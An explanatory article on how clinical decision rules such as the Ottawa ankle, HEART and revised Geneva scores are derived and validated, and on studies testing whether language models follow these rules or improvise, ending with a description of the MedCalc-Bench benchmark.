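# Measuring Whether Language Models Follow Validated Clinical Decision Rules

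## How clinical decision rules are derived and validated, and what it means to follow one

A clinical decision rule is a short procedure, derived from patient data, that combines a few findings into a risk estimate or a recommended action. Doctors use these rules for frequent decisions, such as whether to X-ray an ankle or prescribe antibiotics for a sore throat. Many authors call a rule that gives only a risk estimate a clinical prediction rule. *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine* (Stiell and Wells, 1999) distinguishes rules from clinical practice guidelines. A rule comes from original research and uses three or more variables, while a guideline is an expert body's set of recommendations for care, which may include decision rules but also rests on other evidence and on judgement.

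Patients and doctors now put the same questions to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model may apply the relevant rule, or it may weigh the findings in its own way even though a validated rule exists, which is called improvisation here. Both can produce the same advice, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a rule contains and why people trust it.

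### The Ottawa ankle rules

Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa developed a well-known example in the early 1990s. An adult arrives at an emergency department with a freshly injured ankle and pain near the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the joint. The doctor orders an X-ray if at least one of these holds:

- the bone is tender along the back edge or at the tip of the outer malleolus;
- the bone is tender along the back edge or at the tip of the inner malleolus;
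- the patient could not bear weight right after the injury and still cannot take four steps in the department.

If none holds, the patient goes without an X-ray. A companion rule covers the midfoot, which is why the name is plural.

Fewer than 15% of people who come to emergency departments with ankle sprains have a fracture, yet most get an X-ray, according to the systematic review *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*. Often the doctor already doubts that anything is broken. Thomas McGinn, who has written widely on decision rules, said in an interview for JAMA's *Clinical Prediction Rules* (2022) that the ankle rule gives clinicians the confidence to do what they already wanted.

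That purpose explains how the rule balances two kinds of error. A needless X-ray means some expense, a wait and a small dose of radiation. A missed fracture can cause the patient lasting problems and lead to a lawsuit against the doctor. The designers therefore wanted very high sensitivity (the share of patients with a fracture whom the rule flags) and accepted low specificity (the share of patients without a fracture whom it clears). In the derivation study, *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992), the ankle rule caught all 70 significant malleolar fractures. Its specificity was 40.1%, so about six in ten patients without such a fracture would still have had an X-ray. Even so, the rule would have cut ankle X-rays by 36%.

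### From patients to a rule

Stiell and Wells list six questions to ask of any rule. The first is whether it is needed, that is, whether current practice is wasteful or varies from doctor to doctor in a way that a rule could reduce. The others are whether the researchers derived the rule by sound methods, whether anyone has tested and refined it on new patients, whether it has changed practice, whether it would be cost-effective, and how its makers plan to get it into use.

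Derivation begins with a cohort, ideally made up of every consecutive patient who arrives with the complaint, so that doctors cannot pick out the memorable cases. A study that compares known fractures with known sprains is unsuitable because the researchers have fixed the proportion of fractures. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) notes that case-control designs in general give no absolute risk. The Ottawa group enrolled 750 adults with blunt ankle injuries at two university hospitals over five months, after a pilot with 155 more.

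Emergency physicians recorded 32 findings for each of these patients on a standard sheet before the X-ray. The order matters because a doctor who has already seen the break on the film will press harder on that spot and find it tender.

Findings also have to mean the same thing to different doctors. Researchers usually measure this with the kappa coefficient:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

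A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers have often not tested whether their predictors are reproducible. *Clinical prediction rules* (1997) reviewed rules from four general medical journals and found that only one of 29 studies had done so. The Ottawa group tested its predictors and later measured agreement on the finished rule. When trained physicians interpreted the ankle rule in 116 patients, kappa was only 0.56, even though they had the patient in front of them and three items to check.

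Next comes the statistical model, most often logistic regression. Cowley and colleagues give the example of a rule for nausea and vomiting after surgery. Each factor counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = −2.28 + 1.27 × (female) + 0.65 × (earlier postoperative nausea, or motion sickness) + 0.72 × (non-smoker) + 0.78 × (opioids after surgery)

A patient with none of the four factors has a risk of 9%, and a patient with all four has a risk of 76%. (The formula printed in the review is missing the minus sign before 2.28, which would give a patient with no risk factors a 91% risk.) The Ottawa group also ran logistic regression, but Cowley and colleagues credit the final ankle rule to recursive partitioning, a method that repeatedly splits patients by one finding at a time until it reaches subgroups that share an outcome. The method suits a rule for ruling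 out fracture because the goal is to find a subgroup with no fractures.

Few doctors will compute an exponential at the bedside, so researchers often round the coefficients to points or reduce the model to a checklist. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, write the simplest form as a sum, S = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ, where each r is 1 if the patient meets that item and 0 otherwise. The result is positive when S reaches a threshold τ. The ankle rule fits this form, with three items and τ = 1. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues defend equal weights because people can remember and audit them, and cite older findings that equally weighted sums often predict about as well as optimally weighted ones.

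Scoring each of the four risk factors for nausea as one point loses some information. A non-smoking woman has the same score, 2, as a man who smokes, suffers from motion sickness and will receive opioids, but the full formula estimates her risk at 43% and his at 30%.

### Testing the rule on other patients

A model usually fits the patients it was built from better than it fits other patients. Internal validation estimates how much better, using only the original data. Cowley and colleagues prefer to do this by bootstrapping, in which researchers draw perhaps 500 samples with replacement from the original cohort, repeat every step of model building in each sample, and apply each resulting model to the original cohort. They then subtract the average drop in performance, called the "optimism", from the original model's performance on that cohort.

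Optimism grows when there are many candidate predictors and few outcomes. A common rule of thumb, which simulation studies only partly support, is to have at least ten outcome events per candidate predictor. The Ottawa derivation had 70 malleolar fractures for 32 variables, or about two per variable. By that rule, there was some reason to doubt its perfect sensitivity until it was confirmed in new patients.

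In external validation, researchers apply a rule exactly as published, without refitting it, to patients from another time or place and compare its output with the patients' actual diagnoses. In *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993), the Ottawa group tested the original rules on 1,032 new patients. The ankle rule caught all 121 malleolar fractures, and the foot rule missed one of 49 midfoot fractures. The group then refined both rules and tested them on 453 further patients, where they caught all 50 malleolar and all 19 midfoot fractures. With only 50 malleolar fractures, the confidence interval for the refined ankle rule's sensitivity still extended down to 93%. Unlike the current rule, the 1992 ankle rule also sent everyone aged 55 or over for an X-ray.

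Researchers later tested the rules in other countries. *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) found 100% sensitivity among 200 patients. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 studies of 8,560 adults and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 25%, whereas earlier reviews had put sensitivity between 97% and almost 100%. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 59% to 100%.

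The drop comes mainly from two studies, one Turkish and one Dutch, which account for 113 of the 130 missed fractures in the counts tabulated by Gomes and colleagues. Without them, the remaining counts give a sensitivity of 98%. The counts are not enough to determine whether the rule failed in those two places or people misapplied it. Cowley and colleagues write that rules do worse on new patients partly because clinicians differ in how they interpret and measure the predictors. They also name overfitting and a different mix of cases as reasons.

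The last stage is impact analysis, a comparative study of how care changes when doctors have the rule. An accurate rule may still fail to improve care, because doctors may ignore or misapply it. In *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital that adopted the rules and rose at the comparison hospital. Most rules never reach this stage. Cowley and colleagues cite an evaluation of 434 rules for primary care, of which 12 had undergone impact analysis.

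McGinn, Guyatt and colleagues (2000), in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, turned this sequence into levels of evidence. As McGinn explained the scale to JAMA, a rule that has only been derived is at level 4 and should not be used in practice. A rule reaches level 2, and is ready for broad use, when prospective validation at several sites shows that it is accurate. It reaches level 1, where McGinn placed the ankle rule, when it also has an impact analysis. *Systematic review of risk assessment tools for post-discharge mortality among children* describes level 3 as external validation in a single sample. The labels also vary between sources. The abstract of the 2000 paper describes level 1 more loosely, as validation in a new clinical setting, and Cowley and colleagues reproduce a later five-step scale in which level 1 is the weakest.

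### Discrimination and calibration

The ankle rule gives a yes or no answer, so sensitivity and specificity describe its accuracy well enough. Many other rules give a probability, which can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose a score has assigned each of 60 patients at a new hospital a risk of 10%, 50% or 90%.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Had the outcome | Did not have it | Observed frequency |
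|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the risk threshold at which doctors act. With a threshold of 50%, they act on 25 of the 30 patients who have the outcome, a sensitivity of 83%. They do not act on 15 of the 30 patients who don't have it, a specificity of 50%. Raising the threshold to 90% lowers sensitivity to 50% and raises specificity to 83%.

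Discrimination is how well the predicted risks rank patients who have the outcome above patients who do not, and measuring it requires no cut-off. The usual statistic is the c-index, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Pairing every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not gives 30 × 30 = 900 pairs. In 525 of them the patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk, and another 250 were ties, which count half. The c-index is therefore (525 + 125) / 900 = 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

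Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed frequencies, and here the score does badly at both ends. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, a quarter had the outcome. A doctor who treats anyone above 20% would have left all of them untreated. To put numbers on such errors, statisticians fit a line on the scale of log odds:

ln(observed odds) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

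The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. In the table, the predicted odds are 1/9, 1 and 9, while the observed odds are 1/3, 1 and 3. Since ln 3 is half of ln 9, the slope is 0.5. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1, and its ideal value is 0. It is negative when the predicted risks are too high overall and positive when they are too low. The invented score has an intercept of 0 because its average prediction, 50%, equals the overall frequency, so checking only the average would not reveal that its predictions are too extreme.

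Poor calibration can often be corrected. If the only difference at the new hospital is that the outcome is rarer or more common, Cowley and colleagues advise adjusting the model's baseline risk. If the model is overfitted, they advise adjusting all the coefficients together. Changing the predicted risks in the table from 10%, 50% and 90% to 25%, 50% and 75% makes calibration perfect but leaves every patient's rank the same, so the c-index stays at 0.72. A good AUROC therefore does not show whether 10% of patients given a 10% risk will have the outcome, which matters when language models quote percentages.

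### Five steps in following a rule

All of this evidence applies to the rule as it was written and tested. For the evidence to carry over, a doctor or a language model has to choose the right rule, check that the patient is eligible, extract the values, execute the logic, and turn the result into advice. An error at any step can make the answer wrong even if the other four are done correctly. *The Nitty-Gritty of Clinical Decision Rules* (Carmelli, Grock and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the mistakes emergency physicians make with such rules, and most of them fall under one of these steps.

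Doctors may have several rules to choose from for the same injury. Carmelli and colleagues counted six for head injury alone, with different items and recommended actions. Doctors mix up the items, and some deliberately merge rules. For example, some combine the two main rules for neck injury, although nobody has validated the merged version.

A rule is validated for the kind of patient in its studies, so following it includes checking that the patient is eligible. The pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC), a checklist for excluding a blood clot in the lung, apply only when the doctor already puts the chance of a clot below 15%. The Centor score for strep throat applies to sore throats of less than three days. Both still produce a normal-looking result for a patient outside those limits.

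**Extraction** means reading the values the rule needs from a note or a conversation. "Tender over the outside of the ankle" could mean that the bone is tender at the back edge of the malleolus or that the soft tissue in front of it hurts. Some items are themselves opinions. The HEART score for chest pain grades how suspicious the patient's history sounds, and the Wells score for pulmonary embolism includes whether embolism is the most likely diagnosis.

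**Execution** is applying the rule's logic to values already extracted. Even in a three-item checklist, a single conjunction can change the result. The 1992 ankle rule counted inability to bear weight only if it was present both immediately after the injury and in the emergency department. The summary of the rule by Gomes and colleagues joins the two with "or", which a reader can easily take to mean that either failure is enough. A footballer with no bone tenderness who could not stand on the pitch but walks into the hospital needs an X-ray on that reading but not under the original rule.

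**Turning the result into advice** depends on which actions the rule supports. A negative PERC result rules out a clot for practical purposes, but a positive result carries no recommendation. Everyone over 50 is PERC-positive, and Carmelli and colleagues warn against treating that as a reason to investigate every older patient with chest pain. A pure prediction rule gives only a risk, so someone still has to choose the threshold for acting on it.

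### Why agreement with the rule is not enough

The easiest way to test a language model is to compare its final answer with the rule's output for the same patient. If the two match, the model is concordant with the rule. Rule adherence is a stronger property, which requires the model to select the applicable rule and use that rule's items, weights, thresholds and exclusions to reach its advice.

A model can score well on concordance without adhering to the rule. In the 1992 study, the ankle rule would have spared 36% of X-rays, so it was positive for the other 64%. A program that replied "X-ray" to every patient would have agreed with the rule 64% of the time and missed no fractures. A model that improvises from swelling and severe pain can agree more often, since these often accompany bone tenderness. Mistakes also often leave the result unchanged, because any one item is enough for a positive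 result. If a patient is tender on both sides of the ankle and cannot walk, a model that misreads two of these three items still gives the right answer.

Test cases are informative when the rule and a plausible shortcut give different answers. Under the Ottawa ankle rules, a patient with a badly swollen, bruised ankle doesn't need an X-ray if there is no bone tenderness and the patient can walk, but a model that goes by general severity will probably order one. Testers can also change one item at a time to see whether the advice changes with the deciding item and stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. They can also ask the model for the values it extracted and the score, and check each against the case. Naming the rule doesn't show that the model followed it, since a model can cite the Ottawa criteria and still let the swelling influence its advice.

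Disagreement with the reference answer is also ambiguous, because a model may go through all five steps properly and still differ if the note was vague and the model interpreted "tender" another way. Kappa was 0.56 even among physicians who had examined the patients themselves, so some disagreement of this kind should be expected from anyone. A test that reports only the percentage of matching answers will count it as failure to follow the rule.

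## Chest pain and lung clots: comparing a model's own weights with a published score

Scores that add up points are the easiest clinical decision rules to test a language model against, because the points are public and a few lines of code can calculate the correct total for any patient. A model that improvises also has to give each finding some weight, so testers can ask it for those weights and compare them with the published ones. One series of these experiments began with chest pain, for which emergency doctors have two well-known scores.

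### The TIMI and HEART scores

The TIMI score, named after the Thrombolysis in Myocardial Infarction trials, gives one point for each of seven findings. Its developers used data from a trial in which every patient already had an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or the unstable angina that can precede one. According to *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* (Backus, Six and colleagues, 2011), a regression on 1,957 of these patients identified the seven findings as predictors of death, a heart attack or an urgent need to reopen an artery within 14 days. Totals of 0–2 count as low risk, 3–4 as intermediate and 5–7 as high. *The TIMI Risk Score for Unstable Angina/Non-ST-elevation MI* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) gives the event rate as 4.7% among patients with zero or one point and 40.9% among those with six or seven.

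The HEART score, published in 2008, is meant for anyone who comes to an emergency department with chest pain. Its name is an acronym for its five items.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| ECG (heart tracing) | Normal | Non-specific changes | Significant ST changes, a sign that heart muscle lacks blood |
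| Age | Under 45 | 45 to 64 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors | None known | One or two | Three or more, or known arterial disease |
| Troponin (a protein from damaged heart muscle) | Normal | Up to three times the limit | More than three times the limit |

A total of 0–3 means low risk, 4–6 moderate and 7–10 high. In an early study that Backus and colleagues report, 0.9% of low-risk patients, 12% of moderate-risk patients and 65% of high-risk patients died, had a heart attack or needed a procedure on their coronary arteries within six weeks. *Time-stratified HEART score discrimination and calibration in emergency chest pain* (2026) cites a later study of 2,440 patients in ten Dutch emergency departments, where the rate was under 2% for low-risk patients and over 50% for high-risk patients.

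Backus and colleagues, who include the score's developers, write that the HEART items came from expert opinion, not a regression. The HEART weights therefore began as informed judgement, and a model's might be just as sensible, but researchers later tested the HEART weights on thousands of patients.

### Five chats, five sets of weights

Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, wrote a program that generated two files of simulated patients, one with random TIMI findings for 10,000 patients and one with random HEART findings for another 10,000. They uploaded each file to ChatGPT in five fresh chats, using a September 2023 version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old. In each chat, they asked GPT-4 to score every patient's risk of acute coronary syndrome, and then to give the weight it had assigned each finding.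 GPT-4 had trouble keeping to the 0–7 TIMI scale and the 0–10 HEART scale, so they had it score from 0 to 100 and rescaled the results.

On average, GPT-4's scores were very close to the published ones. Its mean was 3.55 compared with 3.50 for TIMI, and 4.92 compared with 4.99 for HEART. The overall correlation was 0.898 with TIMI and 0.928 with HEART. But GPT-4's scores for individual patients often differed from the published ones, in 45% of cases for TIMI and 48% for HEART. Agreement was perfect only at the two ends of each scale, where it was almost guaranteed because a patient with no findings scores zero under any weights and a patient with all of them scores the maximum.

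The weights that GPT-4 disclosed explain much of this. Here are two of its five sets for the TIMI findings, rescaled to add up to 7:

| Finding | TIMI | Fourth chat | Fifth chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 65 or over | 1 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Three or more risk factors for coronary disease | 1 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| Known coronary disease | 1 | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| Aspirin in the past seven days | 1 | −0.35 | 0.70 |
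| Two or more episodes of severe angina in 24 hours | 1 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| ST changes on the ECG | 1 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Raised cardiac marker, such as troponin | 1 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

A 70-year-old with known coronary disease who uses aspirin and has none of the other findings has a TIMI score of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The fourth chat's weights give 0.70 + 1.40 − 0.35 = 1.75, and the fifth chat's give 1.05 + 1.75 + 0.70 = 3.50, twice as much. According to the MSD Manuals' *Risk of Adverse Events at 14 Days in Unstable Angina or NSTEMI*, 13.2% of patients with 3 points have an event within 14 days, compared with 8.3% of those with 2 points and 19.9% of those with 4. A doctor who read 1.75 as a TIMI score of about 2 would move this patient from the intermediate group to the low-risk group. Nobody has measured how often patients who total 1.75 on the fourth chat's weights have an event, so that total can't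 be converted to a percentage risk.

The negative weight for aspirin is an understandable mistake, since doctors prescribe aspirin to prevent heart attacks. But in the trial data, patients who had taken it within the past week had more events, perhaps because they were sicker to begin with or fell ill despite the drug. Reasoning about what ought to matter can get the sign of a weight wrong, which is one reason to derive weights from patient data.

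Heston and Lewis also generated 10,000 patients with 44 findings from the history and physical examination, which had no matching published score. The five chats varied much more on these patients. At least three agreed on the broad category of diagnosis, such as cardiovascular or gastrointestinal, for 56% of patients, and all five agreed for only 5%. GPT-4 gave many findings a default weight for "convenience" or "brevity" until the prompt told it to consider each one separately. Even then, all five sets of weights added a little cardiac risk for being married.

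### Why a high correlation can hide different advice

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Any score that adds points for most of the findings will rise with the number of findings, as TIMI does, and that alone makes the two correlate highly.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that each finding is present in half of the patients and independent of the others, which fits the mean and spread of the TIMI scores in this experiment. If a model's seven weights add up to 7, the correlation between its unrounded total and the TIMI score is

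r = √(7 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₇²))

For the fourth chat, the squares add up to 9.56, so r is 0.86. Heston and Lewis measured 0.851. For the fifth chat, the formula gives 0.93 and they measured 0.908. Rounding to whole points would explain most of that gap. A model that gave no weight to the ECG and the cardiac marker, and equal weight to the other five findings, would still reach an r of 0.85.

The close match between the formula and the measured correlations also suggests that GPT-4 actually used the weights it disclosed. This is plausible because Heston and Lewis used ChatGPT's data-analysis mode, where the model writes code and runs it on the uploaded file. Each chat probably produced one formula and applied it to all 10,000 patients. The inconsistency would then be between chats, so a doctor who used only one chat would never see it.

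The risk group matters to the patient because a low-risk result can mean going home. Despite the correlation of 0.928, 581 (24%) of the 2,405 HEART patients whom GPT-4 classified as low risk were moderate or high risk by the HEART score. GPT-4 made the opposite error for 238 patients. Agreement was 75% in the low-risk group, 89% in the moderate group and 39% in the high-risk group. These percentages depend on the random mix of patients, which would be different in a real emergency department. Because the patients were simulated, the experiment also can't show how many of the 581 would have come to harm.

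### Telling GPT-4 which score to use

GPT-4 did much better in an experiment that named the score. In *Automated HEART score determination via ChatGPT*, Safranek, Huang and colleagues (2024) had physicians write 24 notes about four invented patients. The researchers then asked GPT-4, in three separate prompts, to grade the history, the ECG and the risk factors from 0 to 2. They left out age and troponin because a simple formula can score these without a language model.

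Safranek and colleagues revised the prompts over three rounds, with 25 repeats per patient in each round. The share of answers without a usable number fell from 5.7% to 0.3%, and the average error in the numerical answers fell from 0.16 to 0.10 points per item. With the final prompts, every HEART total that could be calculated from GPT-4's answers fell in the correct risk group, compared with 81.5% for the older GPT-3.5. The physicians disagreed about one history grade and one risk-factor grade, and a third physician settled both.

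The perfect result comes from four patients, and GPT-4's earlier errors on those same patients had guided the revision of the prompts. Its confidence interval, 96.3% to 100%, is what 100 successes in 100 runs would give, so it reflects repeated runs and is little help in predicting how GPT-4 would do with a fifth patient. The task also differed from Heston and Lewis's. GPT-4 had to read notes, which is harder than reading a table of findings, but it didn't have to choose weights or add up a total. Its small errors on single items mostly left the risk category unchanged, since a HEART score of 5 that should have been 4 is still moderate. Together, the two experiments suggest that letting the model choose its own weights caused much of the trouble in the first one, but too much else changed between them to establish this.

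### All 384 patients of the revised Geneva score

In November 2026 Heston returned to the question in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026). The study tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on a different disease, suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). Heston and Hwang chose the revised Geneva score because all of its items are objective. The Wells score includes a doctor's opinion, so code can't calculate it from the other findings alone.

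| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Earlier clot in a deep vein or in the lungs | 3 |
| Surgery or a lower-limb fracture within the past month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Heart rate of 75 to 94 | 3 |
| Heart rate of 95 or more | 5 |
| Pain on pressing the deep veins of the leg, with swelling of that leg only | 4 |

A total of 0–3 means a low probability of embolism, 4–10 intermediate, and 11 or more high. *Prediction of Pulmonary Embolism in the Emergency Department* (Le Gal et al., 2006) reports that when the score was validated on new patients, 8% of the low group, 28% of the intermediate group and 74% of the high group had an embolism.

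Seven of the findings are either present or absent, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Heart rate has three levels (below 75, 75 to 94, and 95 or more), so the score has 128 × 3 = 384 possible inputs. Heston and Hwang tested all of them, a method known as full enumeration. The chest-pain scores are also small enough to enumerate. TIMI has seven yes-or-no items and therefore only 128 possible inputs, while HEART has five items with three levels each and therefore 3⁵ = 243, so most of the 10,000 cases in each of the earlier files were duplicates.

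Heston and Hwang first tested weight recovery by listing the components of the score, without naming it, and asking Claude for a numeric weight for each. Claude returned the exact published points in all ten attempts. They then put the list into everyday language, changed its order and asked ten more times. Every weight was again correct.

For the main test they described each of the 384 patients in a separate query, said that embolism was suspected, and asked for one word: low, intermediate or high. They never mentioned the Geneva score. They used two wordings, both of which gave age and heart rate as numbers:

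- The **present-and-absent** wording stated for each of the other six findings whether the patient had it.
- The **present-only** wording listed just the findings that the patient had, and added one line to say that anything unlisted was absent.

Without that extra line, the two descriptions would not be equivalent, because a patient may have a finding that the note leaves out. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) examines this problem for six scores. Heston and Hwang ran each wording twice, for 1,536 answers in all. They describe the comparison as exploratory because they wrote the present-only wording after seeing the first results, to find out whether the listed negatives were lowering Claude's estimates.

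The next table gives the number of patients in each category, with the two runs separated by a slash.

| Wording | Revised Geneva category | Claude: low | Claude: intermediate | Claude: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-and-absent | Low (11) | 11 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| | Intermediate (156) | 91 / 103 | 64 / 53 | 1 / 0 |
| | High (217) | 52 / 53 | 72 / 76 | 93 / 88 |
| Present-only | Low (11) | 11 / 10 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
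| | Intermediate (156) | 45 / 38 | 91 / 103 | 20 / 15 |
| | High (217) | 4 / 2 | 78 / 84 | 135 / 131 |

Claude's category matched the score for 41.7% of patients with the present-and-absent wording and 62.6% with the present-only wording, averaged over the two runs. Always answering "high" would match it for 217 of the 384 patients, or 56.5%. Because a miss by two categories is worse than a miss by one, Heston and Hwang relied mainly on a weighted kappa, which in their version penalises the larger miss four times as heavily. Always answering "high" would get a kappa of 0, while Claude got 0.31 with the present-and-absent wording and 0.54 with the present-only wording.

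When the prompt listed both present and absent findings, Claude chose a lower category than the score in all but one of its 448 mismatches. It put 24.2% of the high-risk patients in the low-risk group, compared with 1.4% when the prompt listed only the findings present. At the rates Le Gal and colleagues observed, embolism is about nine times as likely in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group. But Heston and Hwang had no data on patient outcomes, and they call this disagreement with the score, not missed disease.

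### Choosing the score and adding it up

Claude was asked for a single word but often wrote out a calculation first. It did this in 36% and 38% of answers in the two present-and-absent runs, and in 15% and 14% in the present-only runs. These 392 answers are the only ones that show any of the steps behind a category.

About 91% of the answers that Claude explained named a Geneva score, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. The proportion was nearly the same for both wordings. Another 36 answers named the Wells score. So when Claude explained its answer, it had usually chosen the rule Heston and Hwang had in mind.

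Heston and Hwang checked the totals stated in answers that named a Geneva score and did not name Wells. With the present-only wording, 89 of 97 totals (91.8%) were correct, compared with 104 of 197 (52.8%) with the present-and-absent wording. Of the 101 wrong totals, 17 matched the simplified Geneva score, a later version that *Simplification of the revised Geneva score* (2008) introduced because unequal points can lead to miscalculation in an emergency. The rest matched neither version.

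Claude's errors came in applying the score. It had the correct points available, usually named the right score, and was given every value in plain form, yet it reached the wrong sum in nearly half of the assessable present-and-absent answers. This finding covers a minority of cases, since 1,242 of the 1,536 answers had no total to check. In those, Claude may have used the Geneva score without showing it, or relied on a looser impression of risk. The answers with visible arithmetic are also not a random sample, because Claude's own behavior determined which answers included it.

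### Ruling out other explanations

Heston and Hwang asked for the weights but not the cut-offs. Using the right points with higher cut-offs would have made Claude's categories too low, much as they were. But two patients with the same total would still have been in the same category. For example, a patient with a heart rate of 104 and no other finding has 5 points, and so does a patient with a heart rate of 68, an earlier clot and recent surgery. Heston and Hwang compared 3,114 pairs of patients who had equal totals but different numbers of absent findings. Claude put 45% to 57% of these pairs in different categories, depending on the run, so unusual cut-offs can't fully explain its categories.

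When the two patients in a pair were placed in different categories, the one with more absent findings usually got the lower category, by 1,099 pairs to 673 in the first present-and-absent run and by 1,074 to 459 in the first present-only run. The second runs were similar. Heston and Hwang think the explicit list of negatives is the most likely main cause of the gap between the two wordings. The pairs offer only limited support for this, since the imbalance was larger when the prompt did not list the absent findings. Claude may also have partly counted findings instead of adding their points. A patient who reaches 5 points through a fast heart rate alone would then seem less ill than one who reaches 5 with two findings, whichever wording the prompt uses.

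Heston and Hwang tested whether Claude could have been following a consistent set of weights other than Geneva's. They used pairs in which one patient had every finding the other had, plus at least one more. Under any score that only adds points, the patient with more findings can never be in a lower category. Claude put that patient in a lower category in 2.3% to 3.3% of the 12,738 pairs, depending on the run. The test is useful because it does not assume that the Geneva weights are right. However, the violations are few, and a model whose answers vary at random will produce some even if it follows a sensible rule on average.

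Repetition measures how much the answers vary at random. With identical prompts, 102 of the 384 patients changed category between the two present-and-absent runs, and 88 did so between the two present-only runs. For each of these patients, at least one of the two answers disagreed with the score. Claude also gave at least 130 patients the same mismatched category in both present-and-absent runs, since it gave 282 patients the same category twice but matched the score for only 168 patients in one run and 152 in the other. Repetition can therefore expose an unreliable model, but consistent answers are little evidence that a model follows the score, because the program that always answers "high" is also perfectly repeatable.

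Rewording a prompt can reveal inconsistency that repeating it misses. Both wordings gave the same facts about each patient, so a model following the score would have produced the same category for both. Agreement with the score differed by about 21 percentage points between the wordings and by no more than about 4 points between runs of the same wording, so the description of the patient clearly affected the result. The cause is harder to identify because the present-and-absent prompt was longer and denser as well as listing absent findings, and Heston and Hwang did not separate these influences. They could do so by testing further wordings, such as one that puts all the absent findings into a single sentence.

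### What a model's stated weights are worth

GPT-4 reported weights that differed from TIMI's, and its scores were consistent with the weights it reported. Claude reported the same weights as the Geneva score, but its answers were often inconsistent with them. A model's ability to state a rule correctly is therefore a poor guide to whether it will follow the rule, and the weights it reports need to be checked against its answers on actual cases.

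A model's stated weights can be checked against its answers. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices, such as between two apartments, according to hidden weights. They then estimated each model's weights from its later choices and compared them with the weights it reported. The 384 Geneva profiles would allow the same comparison. A regression on Claude's categories would show how much each finding affected its answers, and whether heart rate, for example, counted for less than the 5 points Claude assigned it when asked. Even a perfect match would leave some doubt about the mechanism, because a model can reproduce the results of a weighted sum without calculating one. That hardly matters to a doctor if the match holds for every possible patient. Testing all 384 profiles can establish this for a given wording and set of runs.

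Enumeration treats all combinations of findings as equally common. Each finding is present in half of the 384 profiles, so 57% of the profiles are high risk. Only 11 are low risk, and Claude matched the score in 43 of 44 answers about those. In an emergency department where most patients have few findings, its overall agreement could therefore be considerably better than 41.7%, though its errors on high-risk patients would be just as serious. Enumeration also works only for scores with a few simple items. Heston and Lewis's third file has 44 findings, and the 41 with two possible values alone allow more than two trillion combinations. Because the profiles are tidy lists, enumeration doesn't test whether a model can extract findings from a messy note or decide whether the score applies to the patient.

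Heston and Hwang studied one model and one score, and they call any extension to other scores a hypothesis. They also had Claude add up the score itself. An open-book test, which supplies the text of the rule, would show whether the missing cut-offs mattered. Code can also do the arithmetic. Vera Zúñiga told the newer Claude Opus 5.5 which inputs to look for and let it question a simulated clinician and run a calculator. It chose the correct category for 99.6% of 1,200 synthetic patients.

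## Medical calculators: recalling a formula or applying it

Claude could recite the revised Geneva points and still add them up wrongly, but testing one clinical score can't show how common that error is. MedCalc-Bench covers 55 medical calculators and gives the model a patient note instead of a list of findings. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most widely used public benchmark for computing medical scores.

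### What MedCalc-Bench contains

*MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses 55 calculators from the "popular" list on MDCalc, a website where clinicians look up scores. Nineteen add up points, as the HEART score does. The other 36 are equations. Many of these, such as the formula for LDL cholesterol, only derive one measurement from others, so they are not clinical decision rules.

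The original release has 1,047 questions, at most 20 per calculator. Each question consists of a note, often a published case report, and a request for a named score. GPT-4 extracted the values from the real notes, medical professionals checked them, and code calculated the answers. Twenty-one calculators had no suitable notes, so the team generated notes from templates or had clinicians write them.

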